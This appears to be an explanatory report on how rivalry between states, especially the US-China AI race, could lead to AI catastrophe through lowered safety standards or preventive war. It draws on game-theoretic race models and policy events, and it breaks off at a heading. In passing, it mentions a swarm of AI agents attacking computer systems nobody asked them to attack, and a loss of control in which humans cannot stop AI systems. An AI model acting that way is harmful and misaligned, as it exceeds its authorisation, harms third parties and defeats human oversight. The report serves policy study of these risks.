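# Geopolitical destabilisation and AI catastrophe: how it raises the risk and how stronger institutions might lower it

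## What geopolitical destabilisation is and how it can lead to an AI catastrophe

Geopolitical destabilisation is a worsening of relations between states, or of the rules and channels that manage them, that makes serious conflict more likely. Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence think destabilisation makes an AI catastrophe more likely, even if no government wants one. A catastrophe here means an event or process that kills millions of people or does comparable lasting damage to the social and political order. Bad relations between states can lead to one through war or by making AI development more careless.

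In May 2026 US President Donald Trump postponed a modest AI safety measure, citing competition with China. He was due to sign an executive order under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models before release, but the White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the draft made participation voluntary, expressly ruled out a licensing scheme and dealt mostly with the government's own computer security. Trump signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this version allowed 30 days for government review, down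 from 90 in the unsigned draft.

How much of this was due to rivalry with China is uncertain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) names three people who spoke with Trump in the hours before the cancellation: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein also relay a blunter explanation from one source, that Trump "just hates regulation". The rivalry may have been a motive, or just a useful argument for people with other motives. Either way, it influenced a decision about safety testing without China having to do anything.

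Competition of this kind is an AI race when each side speeds up AI development mainly to get ahead of the other. A race is different from destabilisation, because two states can compete for years within rules that both respect, and relations can also go bad for reasons unrelated to AI. In September 2026, for example, the race between the United States and China continued while the means of managing it improved, at least on paper. On the 13th, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quoted Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Ten days later, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, arrived in the United States for a state visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists among the results a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries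 also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they intend to speed up this work.

### Risks and risk factors

Most lists of dangers to humanity sort them by cause, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids or AI. Each of these is a direct risk, meaning that it could do the damage itself. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord added risk factors, which are conditions that make various kinds of catastrophe more likely or worse without being catastrophes themselves.

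Ord took the idea from global health. Epidemiologists count deaths by disease, but they also ask how much ill health would vanish if nobody smoked, and tobacco then shows up as a cause behind several diseases at once. The same question works for catastrophes. If P(C) is the probability of a catastrophe as things stand, and P(C | no F) is the probability in a world without the factor F, then the factor's contribution is the difference:

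P(C) − P(C | no F)

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six. Ord estimates that ending war between great powers might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points, which would make great-power war at least as important as all natural risks together. These figures are one person's judgement rather than measurements. Such a war could easily be a catastrophe itself on the broader definition used above, but Ord treats it as a risk factor because most such wars would still leave humanity with a future. The contributions of different risk factors cannot be added together. If a disaster requires both hostile governments and a regulator that fails to notice a fault, removing either would prevent it, so the formula counts the full reduction under each.

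Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) brought AI into this scheme in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. Much of the earlier literature had focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, and on what would follow if it pursued goals that conflict with ours. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that much weaker systems can also raise existential risk by changing relations between states, between states and companies, and between states and their citizens, and by distorting the information people act on. Their diagram traces these effects to six possible sources of existential catastrophe.

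Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen rank tension between states as the effect most in need of study, because their diagram links it to five of the six sources of risk. An arms race gives developers a reason to skimp on safety, which raises the risk from misaligned AGI. A great-power war would give governments reasons to build or use nuclear and biological weapons. Tension presumably also raises the risk from environmental and natural disasters, by leaving governments less money and attention to deal with them. The diagram does not link tension to the sixth source, a permanent repressive regime, though even that is debatable. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen rightly call the ranking highly uncertain, since counting the diagram's arrows gives a weak influence the same weight as a strong one.

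They observe that believing a rival is racing can be a risk factor whether or not the belief is true, because it discourages cooperation and makes precautions look like a disadvantage. The May decision fits this description fairly well.

### Chin's pathway from an AI race to war

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), Ze Shen Chin, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, tries to lay out the steps by which AI risks lead to harm. Chin uses three terms from risk management. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is the occurrence that turns it into actual harm, and a consequence is the outcome. Chin describes six AI risks in these terms and classifies each along several dimensions. The geopolitical risk looks unusual compared with a more familiar one, the use of AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

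| | Biological or chemical attack | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI model with the relevant capabilities | A destabilised geopolitical environment |
| Event | Someone releases the agent | Almost any event |
| Consequence | Mass injury and death | International conflict and war |
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Causal path | Linear | Non-linear |
| Order | First-order | Second-order |

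The hazard in the geopolitical risk is a state of the world that is bad from the start, whereas the hazard in the weapon example is a technology that could equally be used in medicine. In Chin's scenario, an AI race raises tension between states, an incident sets off an escalation, and the escalation ends in a war with catastrophic consequences. This can happen without an AI system malfunctioning or a terrorist getting hold of one.

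Chin calls this risk second-order, meaning that it is an unintended consequence of an earlier effect. For example, automation might put many people out of work, and the unemployment might then cause political instability. Here the earlier effect is the race, and the war results from the race rather than from anything an AI system does. Chin does not explicitly apply this label to any of the other five risks. A laboratory can test a model for its knowledge of pathogens, but it cannot find out by testing the model whether two governments are close to war over it. Chin therefore places the remedies in the management of relations between states, and only to a small degree in the development of AI.

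"Non-linear" means that a small cause can have a very large effect. Chin relies on the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed for complex technical systems. When many parts depend closely on one another, minor failures can combine in unforeseen ways and bring down the whole system, even though each part seems to work as intended. Relations between hostile states can behave the same way. One government takes a precaution, the other reads it as preparation for an attack and responds in kind, and the response confirms the first government's fears. Under these conditions it makes little sense to ask which incident would start a war, so Chin does not specify the event.

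Chin offers the Cold War as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for the supremacy of their political and economic models, and wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, which had local and regional causes, grew in scale and intensity because the superpowers had a stake in them. Chin sees the AI race taking the place of the ideological one, and quotes Sacks, the adviser who telephoned Trump in May, as saying that the United States "must win the AI race". The analogy supports one half of the pathway, because it shows a global rivalry making other conflicts worse without anyone having planned it. It gives less support to the other half, because the superpowers never fought the direct war that people feared, despite four decades of hostility. The model leaves out whatever restrained them and whether it would also restrain rivals over AI.

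Chin acknowledges that the model traces a single scenario, that its classification is partly subjective, and that it includes no estimates of probability or severity. The model also leaves the triggering event open. If almost anything can trigger the war, the model cannot be used to distinguish a dangerous year from a safe one, or to explain why most incidents between rivals pass without a war. It is best read as a description of how the harm could happen. Judging how likely the harm is requires evidence on each step.

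### Two directions of cause

Chin describes how AI could lead to war. Bad relations between states can also lead to dangerous AI, and people who talk about "the AI race" often confuse the two pathways.

AI could itself cause geopolitical destabilisation. A government may believe that advanced AI will give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate everyone else. It then has much more to fear from losing than in an ordinary commercial contest. It might consider a preventive war, attacking now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. A promise of good behaviour from the likely winner would not remove the fear, because nothing could hold the winner to it afterwards. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. Nuclear powers also deter each other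 through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and any technology that seems to threaten that ability makes a crisis more dangerous.

When relations between states are bad, governments and companies that fear falling behind have a reason to shorten tests and keep accidents secret. Limits on AI also become harder to agree on, because they depend on verification (checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement), and hostile states are reluctant to let each other check. This could lead to a catastrophe even without a war, such as a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The stakes would be highest with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work.

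Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, shows how this pressure affects someone who takes the danger seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress after a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. Yet the proposal was to slow down without giving up the American lead, and coordination with authoritarian governments was the third of three steps, "to the extent this is possible". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause, partly arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei has a financial interest in this argument, since Anthropic would lose money in a pause. But the argument is not obviously wrong, and it sets a limit on caution that would not exist if the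 two governments trusted each other.

The two directions can reinforce each other. A race worsens relations, and worse relations are a reason to race harder. Chin calls this sort of feedback non-linear. It is still useful to distinguish the two directions because they need different remedies. A hotline between two militaries may stop an incident from becoming a war, but it won't make a company test its models properly.

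Weak institutions make both routes more dangerous. Institutions are the lasting rules and bodies, such as courts, legislatures, regulators and treaties, through which people make and check decisions. In the May episode, Frazier and Rozenshtein were more concerned by the lack of a reliable process for settling disagreements over advanced AI than by the lost order. Without such a process, policy depended on whoever had spoken to the president last. They expect the government to improvise under pressure and overreach when a serious AI-enabled cyberattack comes. A government that makes decisions about testing this way could easily do the same in a military crisis, with less time to think. International bodies can be weaker still. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's observation that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, ran on $1.4 million a year, less than the average McDonald's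 restaurant.

Much depends on who can notice a mistake and force a correction. In a liberal democracy, which combines free elections with the rule of law, separated powers and individual rights, courts and legislatures can overrule a leader. Democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press or other checks by those in power, removes some of that protection. Polarisation can also block a correction, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out, when elected representatives will no longer compromise on the laws needed to address a danger. Civil society, the organised public life outside government and business, may also press for a correction. It includes associations, unions, campaigns, universities and independent media. Days before the cancelled ceremony, the activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures close to Trump's movement urged the president, without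 success, to make tests of advanced models mandatory. If prevention fails, the damage depends on a society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock, keep working and recover.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The main rivals are the United States and China, and estimates of the gap between them vary widely. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports the latest scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis: 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 each for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place. In October, however, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, had put the gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Some of the difference comes from the choice of test. Artificial Analysis added harder software and research tasks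 to its index at the end of October, and 祁 notes that a Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, who points to American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. China's strength is breadth, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares its dozens of strong developers with three American leaders. The most reasonable reading seems to be that the United States leads by some months, and by more on long and difficult work. Because the estimates vary so much, officials in either country can find one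 that supports going faster.

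## How rivalry between states lowers safety standards

A developer far ahead of its rivals can pause to run safety tests without losing its lead, but one that is barely ahead may not be able to. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a mathematical model in which competitors who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

### The race model

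In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number that stands for its skill and resources, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

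A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the other team can accept defeat and expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the loser. Alternatively, the team behind can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking pays if

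s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader more careful than this will lose to a less careful rival, so it picks the highest level that does not tempt the rival to overtake:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Suppose the leading team's advantage is Δ = 0.2, a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If enmity (e) is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. That probability falls to 60% at e = 0.5 and to zero at e = 0.2. The teams' abilities are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes only from their attitude to losing.

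Nobody knows how to measure a real lead or real enmity on these scales, so these percentages are not forecasts. The more useful result is that safety depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity. Halving the enmity makes the leader exactly as careful as doubling its lead. A policy that widens the lead but also makes the rival more hostile, as export controls might, could therefore leave safety unchanged.

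Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The table uses their formulas with enmity set to 1 and each team's capability a random number between 0 and 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
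| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A race with more teams is usually more dangerous. When capabilities are public, a larger field tends to put the two strongest teams closer together. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks that only matter if it wins. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats a large field.

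Openness between rivals, which governments usually treat as a way to build trust, can lower safety standards. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows that it must cut corners, whereas a team that doesn't know where the competitors stand cannot tell whether it needs to. When enmity is low, though, full openness can be safer than secrecy.

### Luck, secrecy and past races

In this model the highest score always wins. Research also involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it for a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

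exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows it approaches the original model. Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because cutting a precaution then buys a larger increase in the chance of winning.

Luck also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. If luck matters enough, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the calming effect outweighs the danger and openness is safer. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in races more decisive than m = 6, the level at which a score advantage of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as secrecy,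 but few governments are ignorant of their own capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. If the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, both states become less careful, since each bears the full burden of its caution but gets only part of the benefit. This version seems closer to AI, where a developer in second place can also lose control of a system.

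They use the history of the atomic bomb to support the claim about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the Americans turned to secrecy and spent heavily. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay for more calculations. The team found that ignition was very unlikely, but some worry lasted until the Trinity test in July 1945. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

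Einstein's remark is good evidence that fear of a rival got the project started. It is weaker evidence that this fear drove the Trinity test, which the United States carried out two months after Germany surrendered, when no competitor was close to a bomb.

The missile race of the 1950s also fits the model only in part. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States could not check this, and it hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. A large and known lead should have let it slow down, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Two other examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues fit better. Sputnik publicly revealed a close race and made the United States speed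 up its own satellite programme, while South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But they chose these cases as illustrations, and the number of missiles a country builds is a poor measure of how many precautions it skipped.

Another model suggests that a bigger lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) examines when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind does not deploy unsafe technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary. Trying to make AI safe by getting far ahead of a bitter enemy could therefore increase the danger.

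### The case for racing

Many people who want the United States to race accept that advanced AI is dangerous but think losing would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in a race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this in *Against racing to AGI* as the essence of the view they oppose. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and, through it, an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed. The US government declared it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

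The claim that democracies must develop advanced AI first rests on what an authoritarian government could do with a decisive strategic advantage. It might abolish free elections in other countries and make its control over people permanent. On this view, a democracy would be more likely to leave other countries alone or to spread its freedoms. That assumes democracies can be trusted with such power, which is disputed.

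Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the argument for racing to build AGI. AGI must be feasible soon, it must give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security must depend on who controls it, and a rival must be racing already or likely to start. Supporters can add that AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and that delay would postpone any such benefits. They can also argue that safety researchers need the most capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants. And if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could become decisive.

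*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing but gives a numerical example that clearly shows the case for it. Suppose the United States believes it could build superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the American government regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it should build, and it need not be reckless or ignorant to reach this conclusion.

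In this example, the United States should instead hold back if haste raised the chance of losing control above 20%, or if its restraint made China less likely to build, enough to bring the 20% below 10%. Supporters of racing tend to treat both numbers as fixed, while their critics mostly argue that racing changes them.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes the less common argument that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. The race models leave out this possibility because they include only the harm that speed does to safety.

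### Replies to the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with a series of payoff tables, which they revise as their argument goes on. The table below combines them and shows the payoff to one of two countries. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner can dominate | After adding the gains from cooperation |
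|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers on the left form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

The reduction from 2 to 1 reflects several dangers that supporters of racing underrate. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, addresses systems with the wrong goals. It would not stop a small group from misusing an obedient AI, a frightened rival from attacking, or companies from gradually handing control to AI because their competitors do. These dangers require laws and agreements, which take time to make. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also complains that politics is slow, comparing political institutions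 to Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard, who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

A race would also damage safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing for dangerous abilities, which is of little use if the pressure to keep up prevents a developer from stopping when a test finds one.

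Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not be enough to dominate. An advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's systems, but not over one that is a single step behind. A rival could stay close by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third level on a five-level scale of security, where the top level can keep out the most capable states.

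Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point, but it is still weakly dominant. Against a country that holds back, racing and holding back both yield 3. Against a country that races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A government would therefore never do worse by racing and would sometimes do better. The final change removes this advantage by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They argue that governments could share safety work and check each other's compliance. This creates a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. The argument is only as convincing as the prospects for cooperation, and they decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what.

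Katzke and Futerman also conclude that states face a trust dilemma, but for different reasons. They accept the main assumption of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this would make racing self-defeating. A rival that believed it would have reason to attack before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be the worst possible thing to lose control of. Even if the United States won the race and avoided both dangers, it might lose its democracy, because the few people in charge of the AI would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

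A country might race to build superintelligence without provoking an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could keep the project secret, but large data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide. Or its rivals could believe they had a good chance of winning, and so prefer to keep competing rather than attack. That requires a close race, and the Armstrong model predicts the fewest precautions when the race is close.

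This reply works best against people who expect a sudden and total victory. Someone who expects AI to bring only a moderate advantage can reject the shared assumption, and most of the argument then fails. The reply also requires both governments to accept that the dangers are real, because a government that thinks superintelligence would be easy to control may still think racing is worthwhile.

Katzke and Futerman argue that governments would not need perfect verification to keep an agreement. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing while the other holds back is worth 2, both racing is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If that value is lowered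 to 2.5, which still leaves a trust dilemma, the chance must be more than two in three.

### RAND's models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, tries to state exactly when racing is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

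If its rival develops at the normal pace, a country that accelerates improves its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that two countries are evenly matched, that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and that a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, whatever its rival does, which is worth 0.25 × 60 = 15. If both governments put the expected loss from catastrophe below 15, each will accelerate. If they put it above 15, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and a mutual race are both stable. A change in their estimates of the danger could therefore be enough to make mutual caution stable or unstable.

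In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because the model assumes that one accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm, so the other may as well compete for the prize. If a second racer made a catastrophe more likely, holding back could be better even when the rival races. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their model, but it deserves more weight because governments often defend racing by saying that the danger will come anyway.

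In a repeated version of the game, the two countries choose again each round, and each round carries some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Restraint can last if each country threatens to race permanently once the other does. It lasts most easily when AGI seems far off and mutual caution brings better interim returns than mutual racing. Caution may not bring better returns, since companies now earn money by releasing more capable models sooner. The closer AGI seems, the more the final prize outweighs the interim returns.

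*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, is gloomier. In its basic model of the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, destabilising new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes the accumulated risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

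In all the models, governments that fear catastrophe enough can have reason to hold back, but almost all the other results differ. Each result follows from the payoffs the modeller chose. The actual behaviour of the United States and China is therefore better evidence than another model.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

There is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment and concentration of resources supported the idea that China was racing to AGI. Abraham and colleagues note signs that China may focus more on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States concentrates on the most capable models.

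Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further and argued that nobody was in a true race in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. But open release is compatible with trying hard to catch up, because a developer that is behind can gain users and undercut the leader by giving its models away.

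All of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and intentions can change quickly, so it supports only limited conclusions about late 2026. China could also have a secret programme, as the Soviet Union did for biological weapons. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, the lack of visible signs is some evidence against one. It seems more likely than not that China has been competing to catch up and to use AI widely, without aiming mainly at superintelligence.

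The United States fits the description of a racer better than China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a racing country as one that avoids rules that slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Trump avoided such a rule when he postponed the testing order in May 2026, and the American export controls slow competitors, although both measures had other motives too. If only one country is racing, the fourth assumption in the case for racing is false. The United States may then provoke the Chinese racing it fears, because Chinese officials can also read its AI Action Plan.

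### Race rhetoric and regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that talk of a race has become an argument against rules of any kind. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and the ban's supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President J.D. Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

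Politicians and companies clearly use the argument, but these examples do not prove that it works. The ban on state regulation never became law, despite the appeal to China. Companies also resist regulation in industries with no foreign rival, and Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves companies that want freedom from regulation and politicians who want simple stories. If so, some of the deregulation would have happened without any rivalry, and competition with China is merely a respectable justification for it. Race rhetoric probably makes weak rules easier to defend and matters most when a decision is already close.

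Abiri also tests whether deregulation would deliver the promised security. It would need to produce a lasting lead, speed up innovation and make the country safer overall, and Abiri argues that it would do none of these. Abiri expects any lead gained by dropping rules to vanish soon, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, since Artificial Analysis's latest scores show a much wider gap, at least on harder tasks.

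Abiri's claim that good rules can help innovation relies largely on research into environmental regulation. Reviews of that research find that rules usually have small effects on competitiveness, which is somewhat reassuring, but rules on car exhausts differ greatly from rules on testing AI. The security argument is stronger because it does not depend on who is ahead. Without oversight, a country's own models could help its enemies spread disinformation or build biological weapons. If every government drops its rules out of fear of the others, all become more exposed and none gains a relative advantage. Teams in the Armstrong model fall into the same trap when they cut their safety precautions.

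### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 one leading developer, Anthropic, slowed down on its own. Amodei announced in the second *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), which modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting.

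The decision counts against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which no competitor would ever slow down alone. It fits the Armstrong model better, because in that model the leader uses its lead to take precautions, and Anthropic had the highest-scoring AI system at the time. Its lead over OpenAI and Google was small, so the Armstrong model would predict a modest sacrifice, which is consistent with the six-week delay.

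The estimate of 2 to 3 days concerns when dangerous capabilities will arrive from any developer, not how safe Anthropic's next model will be. If the main danger comes from the first developer to reach those capabilities, and that developer is Anthropic, six weeks of security work could be much more valuable than the estimate implies. If several developers could each cause a disaster, the work is less valuable because the others have continued development.

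Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the episode is only indirect evidence about rivalry between states. It does show how little one company can postpone dangerous capabilities by waiting. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, the company would have to wait well over a year to postpone them by one month. Chinese models may be up to nine months behind, so a wait that long could use up the entire American lead, which Amodei has said the United States must keep.

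## How fear of a rival's AI could lead to preventive war

A government that expects to lose an AI race could speed up, accept defeat, or attack the leader's AI programme while the lead is still small. The leader has a similar temptation, because an attack could stop its rivals from catching up. Political scientists have a fairly precise theory of when such a preventive war would make sense, and it suggests that a government would need unusual beliefs about AI before it started one.

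### Why states fight over what they could divide

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war, because two governments that know fighting is destructive should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose two states want a prize worth 1, the stronger would win a war for it 70% of the time, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. The stronger state expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war and the weaker one expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8.

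Fearon sets aside leaders who are irrational or who start wars whose harm falls on other people, and asks why rational leaders would ever fight. Neither the lack of a world government to stop them nor one side's expectation of gain is enough to explain war, because a settlement could still give that side more than war would. Fearon finds two convincing explanations, private information and the commitment problem. In the first, each state knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has a reason to bluff about them.

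AI could make governments more likely to misjudge their relative strength. AI is much harder to count than missiles and aircraft, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Each of two rival governments could believe it would win a war. One might even enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

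Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information cannot explain every war. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted, but the more it learned, the more willing it became to fight. A few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on eastern Europe, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". If uncertainty about Hitler's aims had been the only obstacle to a settlement, learning more about them should have made one easier to reach.

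The commitment problem matters most for preventive war. A rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak, and Fearon criticises most accounts of such wars for not asking why it doesn't buy off its rival with concessions, now and in the future. It can promise future concessions, but once it is strong it will no longer have a reason to make them, so its rival can't rely on the promise.

### A worked example

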